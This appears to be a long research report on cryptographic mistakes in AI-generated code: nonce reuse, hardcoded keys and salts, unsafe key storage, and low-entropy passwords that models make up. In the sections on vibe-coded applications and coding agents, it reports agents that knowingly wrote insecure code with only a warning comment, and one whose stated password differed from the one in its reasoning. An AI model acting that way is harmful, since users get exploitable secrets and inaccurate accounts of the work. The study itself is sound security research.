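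These rules can produce both false positives and false negatives. A loop that correctly increases a counter for each message contains no random call, so the analyser would flag it. It would also flag two calls that share a nonce but use different keys, which is safe. The analyser can miss reuse if the program copies the nonce to a variable with another name or passes it to the same function twice.

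Elsayed and colleagues tested the analyser on 20 cases translated into Rust from a Java benchmark, 18 of them flawed. It found 14 of the 18, a recall of 78% (95% confidence interval roughly 55% to 91%), and missed two of the six cases with fixed IVs or nonces. It raised no false alarms, but only two cases were secure. It also passed all six small tests the researchers wrote themselves. These included reuse in a loop, but apparently not reuse across two separate calls, the kind it later found in Gemini's program. The researchers confirmed every finding by hand, but that could not reveal flaws the analyser had missed, so the one reused nonce it found is a minimum.

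They also ran CodeQL with 38 security queries, which produced two alerts, both false and both for the same GPT-4o program. The program created an array of zeros to hold the nonce, then filled it with secure random bytes before use. CodeQL reported the zeros as a hardcoded value because it did not detect that the next line overwrote them.

The paper calls this a 100% false positive rate, which is a strong claim to base on two alerts in one program. CodeQL's *Hard-coded cryptographic value* rates the query that raised them as high precision. The query looks for keys, passwords, salts and IVs written into the source. It is not designed to detect a random nonce that a program uses twice, so it could not have caught Gemini's mistake. CodeQL's failure to report the hardcoded key in the other critical case is a clearer miss.

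### A function that does exist

Elsayed and colleagues attribute 41.3% of the 184 compilation failures to calls to nonexistent functions, but `generate_nonce()`, which they give as an example, does exist. They recommend `generate_nonce(&mut OsRng)` in their security-focused prompt, and Gemini's flawed program calls the function and compiles. RustCrypto added it in August 2022 (*Changelog*, 2023) and uses it in the main example for the version requested in the prompts.

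A missing import may explain many of these errors. `generate_nonce` belongs to the trait `AeadCore`, a named group of functions that a program has to import before calling them. Without the import, the compiler reports that it cannot find the function, and a script that sorts error messages could mistake this for an invented name. Some calls may still have been wrong in other ways, such as using `generate_nonce` as a stand-alone function. The paper's other example, `Nonce::generate()`, appears in newer RustCrypto documentation, so the models may have used a call from a different version.

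This affects the finding about chain-of-thought prompting. The study attributes 46 of that prompt's 56 failures (82.1%) to nonexistent functions, mostly for generating nonces. If many of these were missing imports, the models called the right function but left out a line that the compiler's message would help restore. A coding agent that can run the compiler and edit its code would probably fix this quickly. The models in the study had only one attempt, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the 23.3% compilation rate is weak evidence about agents in use now.

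An earlier version of RustCrypto's documentation used the fixed text "unique nonce" as the nonce in its example, beside a comment saying that nonces must be unique for each message. Code that copies this line compiles and decrypts correctly but uses the same nonce for every message, which can be worse than failing to compile. The analyser found no fixed nonces in the 56 compiled programs, but an assistant could introduce one while trying to repair a failed call.

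### Fixed initialization vectors in Java

Fixed IVs were far more common in an earlier test of Java code. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 in September 2023 for programs that use CBC mode, which needs an unpredictable IV. They wrote three versions of the task and collected 30 answers to each. They ran a static analyser on the 86 programs that compiled, reviewed them manually, and found a predictable IV in 71 (83%).

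One version of the task asked only for decryption, and all 28 programs written for it had a predictable IV. Those cases are less worrying, because a decryption program has to use the IV the sender chose, and a demonstration needs a sample value. Among the programs that encrypted data, 43 of 58 (74%) had a predictable IV.

GPT-4 did much better when the prompt mentioned the IV, in a task that asked it to seed a random number generator and use the output as an IV for encryption. Of the 29 programs that used the intended Java class, 27 had no detected misuse, and the other two used a constant or predictable seed. The model could evidently generate a random IV but usually didn't when the prompt asked only for encryption.

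*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CBC tasks and other Java security tasks with GPT-5.5. When the prompt did not mention security, 36.6% of the valid programs misused a security function. The paper breaks down the results by task but gives no separate rate for predictable IVs. It names key derivation, key storage and secure connections as the main remaining problems for GPT-5.5, which suggests but does not establish that CBC encryption had improved. *CIPHER* treats fixed IVs and reused nonces as separate flaws, and reports that IV and key misuse were among the most common problems in Python.

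As a rough comparison with human code, *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024) reports fixed IVs in 48 of 400 sampled Stack Overflow posts about Java encryption (12%). Many of the 400 posts used a mode that has no IV, but at least 164 used CBC, which needs one, so at most 29% of the posts that needed an IV had a fixed one. This is much lower than GPT-4's 74%, but GPT-4 had to write whole programs, while many posts contain only fragments that may leave out the line creating the IV.

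### Reuse across files and restarts

The Rust and Java programs were short and self-contained, but a real application may keep the same key for months and restart many times. The nonce generator in OxiCrypto, a small Rust library, can repeat nonces after a restart. It combines a fixed prefix with a counter and returns an error if the counter would overflow, so no nonce can repeat while the generator runs. But each new generator starts its counter at zero. A program that restarts every night with the same key and prefix, and sends 1,000 messages a day, would use each of the first 1,000 nonces seven times in a week.

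The code that loads the key, creates the generator and encrypts the message may be in three files, each of which looks correct on its own. The Rust study's analyser reads one file at a time, so it would probably miss the problem.

libsodium's *AES-256-GCM*, the documentation for a widely used C library, recommends starting from a random nonce and increasing it by one for each message. A program that restarts can then pick a new random starting point. If it has k runs of m messages each, and N nonces are possible, the chance that any two runs overlap is roughly k²m/N. With 2^10 runs of 2^20 messages and 96-bit nonces, this is 2^-56. Choosing a random nonce for each of those 2^30 messages would give a collision chance of about 2^-37.

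*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compares agents working in secure and insecure C and C++ code, and reports that insecure existing code can lead them to write vulnerable code. The study did not test nonces, but an agent could plausibly introduce a vulnerability by calling an existing helper function that returns a fixed IV.

*SecProbe* (2026), a test of coding agents on security tasks, includes a case involving a different kind of nonce, a one-time number that stops an attacker from resending an old request. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 repaired other security checks but did not make the program check whether a nonce had already been used. Resending an identical request still failed because its version number was outdated, so a simple replay test would have missed the flaw. *SecProbe* exposed it by combining the used nonce with the current version number.

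Vulnerability databases may also undercount nonce reuse because they label it inconsistently. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) describes a case of repeated AES-GCM nonces that the US National Vulnerability Database lists under CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information. Anyone counting entries under CWE-323, the category for nonce reuse, would miss it.

### Libraries that control the nonce

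A library can prevent some of these mistakes by giving the programmer less control over the nonce. In ring, another Rust library, programs cannot copy a nonce, and encryption takes ownership of it, so Gemini's second call would not compile. A programmer can still create two nonces from the same twelve bytes. A counter can also restart from zero, because ring's automatic nonce sequences depend on code that the programmer supplies.

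Other libraries generate the nonce themselves. Google's Tink does not accept one as an input to AES-GCM. Amazon keeps ring's interface in its Rust library, aws-lc-rs, for compatibility, but advises programmers to use `RandomizedNonceKey` instead. This key type generates random nonces automatically, according to its source file, *rand_nonce.rs*. With this interface, a program cannot pass the same nonce to two encryption calls by mistake, and restarting the program does not reset a counter.

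Random nonces still depend on a working generator and can repeat by chance, so NIST limits AES-GCM to 2^32 messages per key. XAES-256-GCM, a variant of AES-GCM, uses 192-bit nonces, so a program could encrypt 2^80 messages before reaching the same risk of a collision. However, RustCrypto's *XAES-256-GCM* warns that its implementation has had no security audit. Bitwarden, a password manager, limits how much it encrypts with each key, and its *aes_gcm.rs* says developers must use a fresh key for each message or small set of messages to avoid nonce reuse.

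### Encryption that tolerates reuse

AES-GCM-SIV limits the damage when a nonce does repeat. In ordinary GCM, the keystream depends only on the key and the nonce. AES-GCM-SIV first computes the authentication tag T from the key K, the nonce N, the associated data A and the whole message P. It then uses the tag to produce the keystream S:

T = tag(K, N, A, P)

C = P ⊕ S(K, N, T)

With AES-GCM-SIV, two different messages almost certainly get different tags, and therefore different keystreams. Combining the encrypted messages then no longer cancels the keystream out. An observer can recognise a repeated message only if the nonce, key and associated data are also the same. Gemini's two calls had different associated data, so AES-GCM-SIV would also have hidden that their messages matched.

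With this method, however, the program must process the whole message before it can output any encrypted data, so it is unsuitable for live streams. A fixed nonce can also still leak information. Suppose a medical database encrypts a column of yes-or-no answers with one key, one nonce and no associated data. Every "yes" then has one encrypted value and every "no" has another, so anyone who can read the database can count the two groups and may be able to guess which is which.

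Such designs help only if the assistant's code uses them. In the Rust study, the prompts named libraries that let the programmer supply the nonce and did not direct the models to a safer interface.

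## Hardcoded keys, weak key derivation and unsafe storage

Even a program that never repeats a nonce depends on a secret key, which it must create or derive from a password, store, and eventually replace. The most detailed counts of mistakes at these steps come from *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, the study by Mousavi and colleagues in which GPT-4 wrote programs with fixed IVs.

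### Forty-eight Java tasks

Mousavi and colleagues wrote three tasks for each of 16 security functions, such as encrypting text or storing a key, without any hints about secure coding. They requested 30 answers per task, or 1,440 in all. Of these, 1,057 were valid programs, and 946 used the intended Java library. About 70% of the 946 misused the library, and in 23 of the 48 tasks, every program they checked misused it.

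The 70% covers much more than keys. All the programs for Google logins and fingerprint checks failed, as did 62% of those using Java's standard cryptographic library. Mousavi and colleagues note that the 62% is close to the 64% that Hazhirpasand and colleagues found in open-source Java projects, and suggest that GPT-4 may reproduce patterns from its training code. That is plausible, but the 64% is a share of individual uses rather than programs, so the close match may be a coincidence.

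The researchers first looked for misuse of the cryptographic library with CryptoGuard, a static analyser that follows values through a program and can detect, for example, that the bytes of a key came from fixed text. CryptoGuard raises few false alarms but misses many flaws. On MUBench, a collection of known misuses, all its reports were correct, but it found only 49% of the flaws. The researchers therefore also read the programs, removing false alarms and adding misuses that the tool had missed.

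The researchers report only the combined result. If CryptoGuard missed as much in GPT-4's code as it did on MUBench, they found about half of the misuses by reading the code themselves, so those findings depend on what they counted as misuse. For libraries outside cryptography and secure connections, they checked the code entirely by hand, then asked three security-minded developers to verify the results. The developers agreed with every finding, but each saw only a third of the programs and was confirming the researchers' verdicts.

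The table adds up the three tasks for each function.

| Step | What the program had to do | Flaw | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Encrypt or decrypt, no mode named | Constant or predictable key | 37 of 89 (42%) |
| Creation | Encrypt or decrypt in CBC mode | Constant or predictable key | 77 of 86 (90%) |
| Creation | Authenticate a message with a secret key | Constant or predictable key | 84 of 88 (95%) |
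| Creation | Encrypt or sign with a key pair | Key too short | 65 of 168 (39%) |
| Creation | Seed a generator and use its output | Constant or predictable seed | 3 of 87 (3%) |
| Derivation | Turn a password into a key | Constant or predictable salt | 57 of 69 (83%) |
| Derivation | Turn a password into a key | Hardcoded password | 33 of 69 (48%) |
| Derivation | Turn a password into a key | Fewer than 1,000 repetitions | 3 of 69 (4%) |
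| Storage | Save a key, token or certificate | Hardcoded password | 59 of 59 (100%) |

The researchers excluded programs that used the wrong library before counting misuse, so these counts miss a few of the worst mistakes. Two of the excluded programs drew numbers from an ordinary random function instead of `SecureRandom`, and four turned a password into a key with a plain hash.

### Creating a key

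One of GPT-4's programs created its key like this:

```java
byte[] key = "ThisIsASecretKey".getBytes("UTF-8");
```

The hardcoded key has 16 characters, a length AES accepts, so the program runs and decrypts its own output, but anyone who reads the source code can decrypt that output too.

GPT-4 used a constant or predictable key in 6 of 30 programs when the prompt asked only for encryption, 12 of 29 when it asked for both encryption and decryption, and 19 of 30 when it asked only for decryption. A decryption program needs the sender's key, just as it needs the sender's IV.

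Adding "in CBC mode" to the same tasks raised the counts to 23 of 28, 26 of 30 and 28 of 28. The programs needed a key either way, so the need for a sample value doesn't explain the increase. GPT-4 may have learned CBC from public examples that declare a fixed key and a fixed IV side by side, as one program printed in the paper does, but the study didn't test this.

All 89 programs for the tasks that named no encryption mode contained some misuse, usually ECB mode, which 86 of them used. ECB turns identical blocks of a message into identical encrypted blocks. Java defaults to ECB when the code doesn't specify a mode.

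GPT-4 also created short keys for public-key encryption and signatures, typically RSA keys of 1,024 or 512 bits, when the recommended minimum is 2,048. Developers might plan to replace a sample key before release, but they wouldn't plan to replace a key length, so the model more likely learned the short lengths from old code.

Seeding was much better, with 3 misuses in 87 programs, and even that count may overstate the problem. In the paper's example, the program creates a `SecureRandom` object and calls `setSeed` with the system time. Most current Java generators mix that value with their own seed, so the call does no harm. An older one, SHA1PRNG, uses only the supplied value if the program calls `setSeed` before first requesting random bytes.

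### Deriving a key from a password

A constant salt is easy to overlook because it makes the program simpler. The same password gives the same key on every run, so the program can decrypt its own files. With a random salt, the program has to store the salt with the encrypted data and read it back later. GPT-4 used a constant or predictable salt in 83% of its key-derivation programs.

The low failure rate for repetitions, 4%, depends on the minimum required. Mousavi and colleagues accepted 1,000, while Wickert and colleagues required 10,000. In 2023 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommended 600,000 for PBKDF2 with the SHA-256 hash. By that standard, far more than 4% of the programs would probably have failed.

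How often GPT-4 hardcoded a password varied with the wording of the prompt. Two of the three tasks mentioned "a user's password", and 11 of the 43 programs written for them (26%) had a password in the source. The third asked for "password-based key derivation" without mentioning a user, and 22 of 26 programs (85%) had one. GPT-4 could write a program that asks for a password, and mostly did when the prompt implied that a person would supply it.

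Key derivation was still a weak point for GPT-5.5 when Lu, Spero and colleagues repeated the Java tasks.

### Storing a key

Java programs can keep keys in a keystore, a file protected by a password. The three storage tasks didn't specify where the password should come from, and all 59 programs hardcoded one in the source. Anyone who obtains both the program and the file can open the keystore. The 23 programs written for one task exposed no secret, because they stored an SSL certificate, which is public, but the flaw is more serious in the other 36.

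In the same study, all 47 programs that used Google's OAuth library to connect to Google accounts kept the application's own secret in the source or in a local file. Some of these cases may be harmless, since Google doesn't treat that value as confidential in software installed on a user's device. Users' access tokens are more sensitive, because anyone who holds one can reach that user's data. All 27 programs that saved access tokens stored them locally without encryption.

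### Secrets in deployed applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined software that was already public, whereas a short answer to a Java prompt may never run outside the experiment. Vibe coding means building an application by describing it to a coding agent, with little human review of the code. The researchers searched GitHub for projects that carried traces of Claude Code, a command-line agent, or Lovable, a platform for building web applications. They kept projects in which AI had written the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the code. They then drew 200 at random from the 984 such web applications that had a live site.

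Coding agents audited each application four times, using two models and two sets of security instructions, and produced 11,150 raw reports. After merging duplicates, the researchers had another agent test each reported flaw with a harmless probe. Two researchers then checked the remaining cases and kept a flaw only if both considered it exploitable. This left 1,186 flaws in 91% of the applications.

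Deng and colleagues classed 112 of the flaws as cryptographic failures and found at least one in 73 of the applications (36.5%). They rated 88 of the 112 (79%) critical or high in severity, compared with 66% of all flaws. Configuration accounted for 33 of the 112, and 28 of those were critical.

The 36.5% covers all cryptographic failures, including weak ciphers and unencrypted data as well as hardcoded keys, so it isn't the share of applications with an exposed key. Many exposed secrets fall under a different category, supply chain failures. The paper doesn't give a separate total for keys.

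Its individual cases show more about what goes wrong in storage. One application kept login tokens in the browser after "encrypting" them with base64, a text encoding that anyone can reverse because it has no key. In another, the project's instruction file told the agent to disguise an OpenAI API key by shifting its characters one or two places, supposedly to make it safe to commit to the repository. The agent followed the instruction without questioning it.

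A third application called `crypto.createCipherGCM`, a function that doesn't exist in Node.js. Unlike Rust, which rejects such a call at compile time, JavaScript raises an error only when the line runs, and the application's error handling let the secrets store keep running without effective encryption. Only 13 of the 1,186 flaws came from invented technical details. Deng and colleagues suggest that most such mistakes break something visible, so developers fix them before release.

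Unsafe storage can also undermine careful password hashing. A fourth application exported its database to a backup file that the user was meant to keep out of the repository, but the user committed it to public GitHub. The file contained email addresses and password hashes. The format of the hashes indicates bcrypt, a deliberately slow function suited to passwords, so the application had probably hashed the passwords properly. The backup still exposed the hashes to anyone who wanted to start guessing the passwords.

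*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reported an earlier check of seven small vibe-coded products that also found hardcoded secrets and insecure storage. The check relied on one automated scanner, so it adds little to the larger study.

### Replacing a key

Key replacement has received the least attention, and none of the 48 Java tasks required it. Replacing a hardcoded key takes more than changing one line, because the program must still decrypt old data with the old key and new data with the new one. A program written around a single constant therefore has to be changed to hold both keys and to record which key each stored item uses.

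According to an entry from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, every installation of a firmware updater from EnergizeLab shared one hardcoded AES key. An attacker who extracts the key can forge firmware for any device that trusts it, and the manufacturer can recover only by changing the key on all those devices. The entry doesn't indicate that AI wrote the code.

Deng and colleagues attribute 72 of the flaws in their study to steps that the agent left to the user and nobody took, such as changing default passwords and excluding files of secrets from the repository. An experienced developer might take these steps routinely, but many vibe coders don't know they're necessary.

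A secret used for two purposes is harder to replace, and a leak affects both uses. OpenClaw, an AI agent project, could use its login token as the secret for disguising the owner's ID in prompts sent to outside model providers. According to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, someone who saw those prompts could work out the token from the disguised IDs. The attacker would have to guess the token and check each guess against the IDs, so a long random token should resist the attack. OpenClaw's developers rely heavily on AI, but the GCVE entry doesn't establish that AI wrote this code.

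### AI-written code in vulnerability records

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) records describe publicly disclosed software flaws and the affected versions, but normally omit whether a person or an AI assistant wrote the code. CIRCL lists 762 vulnerabilities under CWE-321, the entry for hardcoded cryptographic keys, and nobody knows how many of them an assistant introduced.

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tries to identify security flaws introduced by AI coding tools. Its software starts from the commit that fixed a flaw and traces the affected lines back to the commit that introduced them. It then looks for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address. Finally, a language model judges whether that commit caused the flaw, according to the project's own description.

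By March 24, 2026, the tracker had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 flaws to AI tools. Only about 11,000 of the advisories (24%) had a fix it could trace, and the 78 confirmed cases are less than 1% of those.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the project's founder, Hanqing Zhao, estimated that the true number of cases in open-source software was five to ten times as high. Claude Code appears most often partly because it always signs its commits, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories, but its developers had removed most signs of AI use, so Zhao's team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20.

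None of the ten most recent entries on the tracker's front page in March was a hardcoded key or a weak random source. One did involve cryptography, a flaw in the wolfCrypt library to which Devin, a coding agent, had contributed. An attacker with physical access to a small ARM chip could expose keys by disturbing the hardware during a computation. This library flaw has little to do with the mistakes in application code described so far. In another entry, an attacker could use a cross-site scripting flaw in Anchorr to steal all the program's secrets, because one of its web addresses returned them.

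Ten entries are too few to show that hardcoded keys are rare. If hardcoded keys made up 5% of AI-linked flaws, a random sample of ten would contain none about 60% of the time. CVE records also mostly cover software that people download and run themselves. A key hardcoded in the source of one company's website rarely gets a CVE number, and many of the secrets in vibe-coded applications are of that kind.

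Several 2026 records do describe secrets that look like forgotten placeholders. They involve programs that sign login tokens, so that the server can recognise a user without asking for the password again. The pattern is usually similar to this:

```javascript
const secret = process.env.JWT_SECRET || 'dev-secret-change-me';
```

The program reads its signing secret from a setting on the server. If the secret isn't set, the program silently uses one hardcoded in the source, so anyone who has read the source can forge a login.

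Cloud CLI, a web interface for Claude Code, had a fallback secret ending in "change-in-production" (OSV, *GHSA-gv8f-wpm2-m5wr*). Together with two other flaws, this let an attacker without an account run commands on any installation with the default settings (GitLab, *CVE-2026-31975*, 2026). The self-hosted server of clawvet had a fallback secret ending in "change-me" and repeated it in the example settings file (NVD, *CVE-2026-62241 Detail*). SOCFortress CoPilot, a product for security teams that is unrelated to GitHub's Copilot, also had a fallback secret, which its standard installation used (NVD, *CVE-2026-42869 Detail*).

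None of these records links the code to an AI assistant. They show that published software can contain a placeholder secret whose text is an instruction to change it, but people were leaving default passwords in place long before AI wrote code.

### Flaw or placeholder

A developer might object that `ThisIsASecretKey` is obviously a placeholder, included because the prompt asked for a small working program that needed a key, and that any sensible person would replace it before using the program. On this view, the 90% and 95% rates in the Java study mostly measure how models write examples.

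Some of the study's results support the objection. Constant keys were most common in decryption tasks, where the program couldn't make its own key, and hardcoded passwords were much less common when the prompt mentioned a user. Mousavi and colleagues also ignored the explanations around the code, in which GPT-4 sometimes recommended something safer than it had written. For example, an answer might use the outdated MD5 hash but suggest SHA-256 in the text, and a reader who followed that advice would end up with better code than the study scored.

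The objection doesn't explain everything in the table, though. A program can generate a random salt or a key of the right length in one line, so neither needs a sample value. The objection also doesn't explain why constant keys became so much more common when the prompt mentioned CBC.

The vibe-coded applications provide the best evidence on whether placeholders reach production. Deng and colleagues attribute 174 of the 1,186 flaws (15%) to demonstration code, including static demo keys and dummy encryption. Another 50 (4%) came from temporary code that nobody finished, such as a login page with a comment about adding the password check later. These applications were live, and both reviewers had judged each flaw exploitable. The paper doesn't count key flaws separately, and most of the flaws probably involved access and login checks, but they reached the public in the same way as the placeholder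 keys.

The same study tested whether a different model, a different prompt or added security instructions would prevent the flaws. The researchers restored projects to the point before a flaw appeared, gave an agent the task again, and checked whether the flaw returned. For 14 demonstration-type flaws, GPT-5.6-Terra reintroduced the flaw in 13 of 42 runs (31%). When the prompt also said the code should be ready for production, this fell to 5 of 42 (12%). Detailed technical instructions instead raised it to 23 of 42 (55%), possibly because the agent followed them too literally.

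The drop from 31% to 12% suggests that the agent often could have written the safer version. It may have taken the original request as one for a demo, but the experiment didn't test this. There were only three runs for each flaw under each prompt, and the researchers chose flaws that an agent had already introduced once, so the results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary request produces a placeholder.

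In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw of any kind returned (21%), the agent had recognised the risk but wrote the insecure code anyway, often adding a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. A warning in the code doesn't reliably protect users, because someone who can't read code may never see it.

It matters more whether the program works while the placeholder is still there. Some of GPT-4's Java programs used undefined names for API keys, so they couldn't compile until someone supplied a value. Mousavi and colleagues counted these programs as valid despite the errors. A missing name is inconvenient in a demonstration, but it can't reach production unnoticed. The login-token code can be made equally strict:

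```javascript
const secret = process.env.JWT_SECRET;
if (!secret) throw new Error('JWT_SECRET is not set');
```

These two lines prevent the server from starting until someone provides a secret. They don't check whether the secret is strong, so the server will still start if a user copies "change-me" from an example settings file.

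## Passwords and keys that the model makes up itself

A language model can write a string of mixed letters, digits and symbols that, unlike "change-me", looks like the output of a password generator, although no generator has run. The model produces the string the same way it produces the surrounding words, so someone else who makes the same request may get the same string. People are also bad at inventing random passwords, but their habits vary, while a popular model repeats the same patterns for millions of users.

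### How a model picks the next character

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a random-looking password, most tokens are single characters. At each step the model gives every token i in its vocabulary a score z_i, and the software that runs the model converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the most likely tokens dominate. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

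A password generator has to pick every allowed character with equal probability, but a language model is trained to give likely continuations a high probability. The model's sampling is also only as unpredictable as the random number generator it uses, which is there to vary the wording of answers and may not be cryptographically secure.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* measured this unevenness directly, using the probabilities that several open models assigned to each digit when asked for a random one. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think put 69% on the digit 3. Its base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and reason, gave each digit between 6% and 14%. The min-entropy was therefore about 2.9 bits before that training and 0.5 bits after it. An even choice among ten digits has 3.3 bits.

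*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found the same pattern in Meta's Llama 3.1. West and Potts collected 1,500 random integers from 0 to 10 from each of several versions. The versions trained further than the base model strongly favoured 7, and most were at least ten times as far from an even distribution as the base model. Larger models did worse than smaller ones. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the base model most often produced three repeats, as a truly random source does, but the other versions most often produced none.

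### Fifty requests for a password

The main evidence on passwords comes from *Vibe Password Generation*, published by the security company Irregular in February 2026. The company sent Claude Opus 4.6 the request "Please generate a password" 50 times, each time in a new conversation, and got 30 different passwords. One appeared 18 times, three appeared twice, and 26 appeared once.

No password contained the same character twice, which fits the avoidance of repeats that West and Potts observed. Only about 16% of 16-character passwords drawn uniformly at random from 70 characters would have no repeats.

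Using a new conversation for each password matters because a model can see its earlier answers within a conversation and avoid repeating them. A commenter on Schneier (2026), *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*, could not get Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repeat a password, though the first 50 all began with a capital letter. This informal test was apparently done in one conversation, so it would not have shown whether other people were getting the same first password.

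Irregular estimated the entropy of Claude's passwords from how often each character appeared at each position. The calculation assumes 70 possible characters: 52 letters, 10 digits and 8 symbols. An even choice among them has log2(70) = 6.13 bits. The first characters of the 50 passwords were far from even:

| First character | Passwords | Probability p | Contribution, −p log2(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
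| Capital G | 26 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Second most common | 9 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Third most common | 7 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Four others, twice each | 8 | 0.04 each | 0.74 in total |
| All | 50 | 1.00 | 2.08 |

The first character had 2.08 bits of entropy, making it about as unpredictable as an even choice among four characters. Adding up the entropy of all 16 positions gave about 27 bits, compared with 98 for a truly random password.

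For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the researchers could use the model's own probabilities, because OpenAI's API can return them for the five most likely tokens at each step. In the one 20-character password they analysed, the first character had 2.19 bits of entropy, most of the others had less than 1, and the model had at least a 99.7% chance of choosing one particular digit near the end. The whole password had about 20 bits of entropy, compared with more than 120 for a random password of the same length.

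The 20-bit figure is a rough estimate because it comes from one password and treats all tokens outside the top five as a single token. These simplifications cannot plausibly explain a 100-bit gap.

### Why 27 bits is too generous

The 27-bit estimate is probably too high because it adds up the entropy of each position as if the model chose each character independently. But all 26 passwords that began with a capital G continued with the same seven characters. When characters depend on each other, the entropy of the whole password is lower than the sum over its positions. A sample of 50 also misses some rare characters, which lowers the estimate, but probably by much less than assuming independence raises it.

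Shannon entropy is also the wrong measure for an attacker's first guess. The most common password made up 18 of the 50, or 36%, so the min-entropy is

−log2(0.36) ≈ 1.5 bits.

In this sample, guessing the most common password would have worked more than a third of the time, compared with one time in 134 million if Claude had chosen evenly among 2^27 passwords. With only 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the most common password's share is about 24% to 50%, which corresponds to a min-entropy of 1 to 2 bits.

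The 18 users who received the common password would have had almost no protection against someone who knew that Claude often generates it, while the 26 whose password appeared once would have been harder to attack.

The risk also depends on how many guesses the attacker gets. Irregular says cracking would take seconds, but this assumes the attacker has stolen a fast hash of the password and can test guesses without limit. A login page that locks an account after ten wrong guesses would stop a search through a million candidates, but it would do little against an attacker whose first guess is right a third of the time. Either way, the attacker has to suspect that the password came from a particular model.

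### Replications

The secret-scanning company GitGuardian repeated the test with 40 models from 11 providers and collected 200 passwords from each. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest share of unique passwords, 35%. The open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models had between 50% and 60%. Llama 3.3 70B used the same six-character sequence in 96% of its passwords.

Models in the GPT-5 family produced no duplicates, but this is weak evidence that their passwords are strong. A model that chose evenly among only 2^20 passwords would still produce no duplicates in a sample of 200 about 98% of the time, so the result is consistent with the 20-bit estimate for GPT-5.2. Irregular's sample of 50 GPT-5.2 passwords contains one duplicate.

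The most common password changes with the test conditions. GitGuardian found that passwords from Claude Opus always began with a lowercase letter, whereas more than half of those Irregular collected began with a capital G. Sky News described another set of 50 Claude passwords from Irregular, with 23 unique values and a different most common password, which appeared 10 times, giving a min-entropy of 2.3 bits. Irregular notes that it reached Claude through Amazon's cloud service, without the standing instructions that the consumer app adds to each conversation. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) found that models' "random" numbers also differed with the model and the language of the prompt. The 36% figure therefore applies to one setup, but the strong bias appears in all of them.

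Kaspersky (2025) had earlier tested 1,000 passwords from ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek. By the company's own measure, 88% of DeepSeek's passwords were too weak, as were 87% of Llama's and 33% of ChatGPT's. Kaspersky sells a password manager, and its measure is not comparable with the entropy estimates. Many of the flaws were visible, since 26% to 32% of each model's passwords lacked a digit or a symbol. The Claude passwords from 2026 had both, which makes their weakness harder to notice.

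### Why strength meters and temperature don't help

Password strength meters rate these passwords very highly. Irregular reported that the password manager KeePass rated one of the Claude passwords at around 100 bits of entropy, and that zxcvbn, a widely used strength estimator, put the time to crack it at "centuries". A checker used by Sky News gave a cracking time of 129 million trillion years.

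A password strength meter evaluates a single password by its length, the kinds of characters in it, and any dictionary words or familiar patterns. If it finds no pattern, it counts nearly the full 6.13 bits for each character, or about 98 bits for 16 characters. It cannot account for the most important fact, that the same source has produced the same password many times.

Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, which reduces the bias in the model's choices but cannot remove it. If one character is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 100^(1/T) times as likely at temperature T. That is about 720 times as likely at 0.7, the setting in the main tests, and 10 times as likely at 2.

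At a temperature of 1.0, the highest allowed for Claude, Opus 4.6 still produced its most common password in two of ten requests. At 0, it produced that password in all ten. Ten requests are too few to show whether the higher setting helped a little.

Open models allow much higher temperature settings. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* tested temperatures up to 10, and the models' choices still failed statistical tests of evenness. At the extreme settings, the models often failed to answer in the requested format. This is a basic limit of raising the temperature, because it flattens the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, including tokens that don't belong in a password.

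### Writing a secret or running a generator

A coding agent can avoid the problem by running one command, such as `openssl rand`, which prints bytes from a CSPRNG. Irregular tested several agents and found that they did not always use such a command, even though one was available.

| Agent and model | "Please generate a password" | "Please suggest a password" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | Usually wrote the password itself, sometimes ran `openssl rand` | Not reported |
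| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Usually ran `openssl rand` or similar | Wrote the password itself |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash | Usually ran `openssl rand` | Wrote the password itself |
| Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex | Wrote the password itself in the reported runs | Not reported |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | Sometimes used a secure generator, several times wrote the password itself | Not reported |

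The researchers give no counts for these tests, so "usually" could mean anything from just over half to nearly always. They also tested Cursor and Antigravity, two other coding tools, but don't report separate results for them.

Few users would expect changing "generate" to "suggest" to affect security. Perhaps the models treat "suggest" as a request for an example and "generate" as a request to run something. In the reasoning displayed before its answer, Opus 4.5 described the task as a simple request that needed no tools. GPT-5.2-Codex's reasoning in one run included a plan to create the password "locally, without external tools", and in another run it gave a different password from the one in its reasoning.

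An agent may need a password partway through another job, so many users get one without asking for it. Some agents often generated a password properly when asked for a "secure" MariaDB database server, but could use one the model made up when asked for a MariaDB server and then asked to configure its main user. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, also made up a password when it registered an account on a website. Schneier is not surprised that the passwords are weak, but he sees a problem with agents creating accounts on their own.

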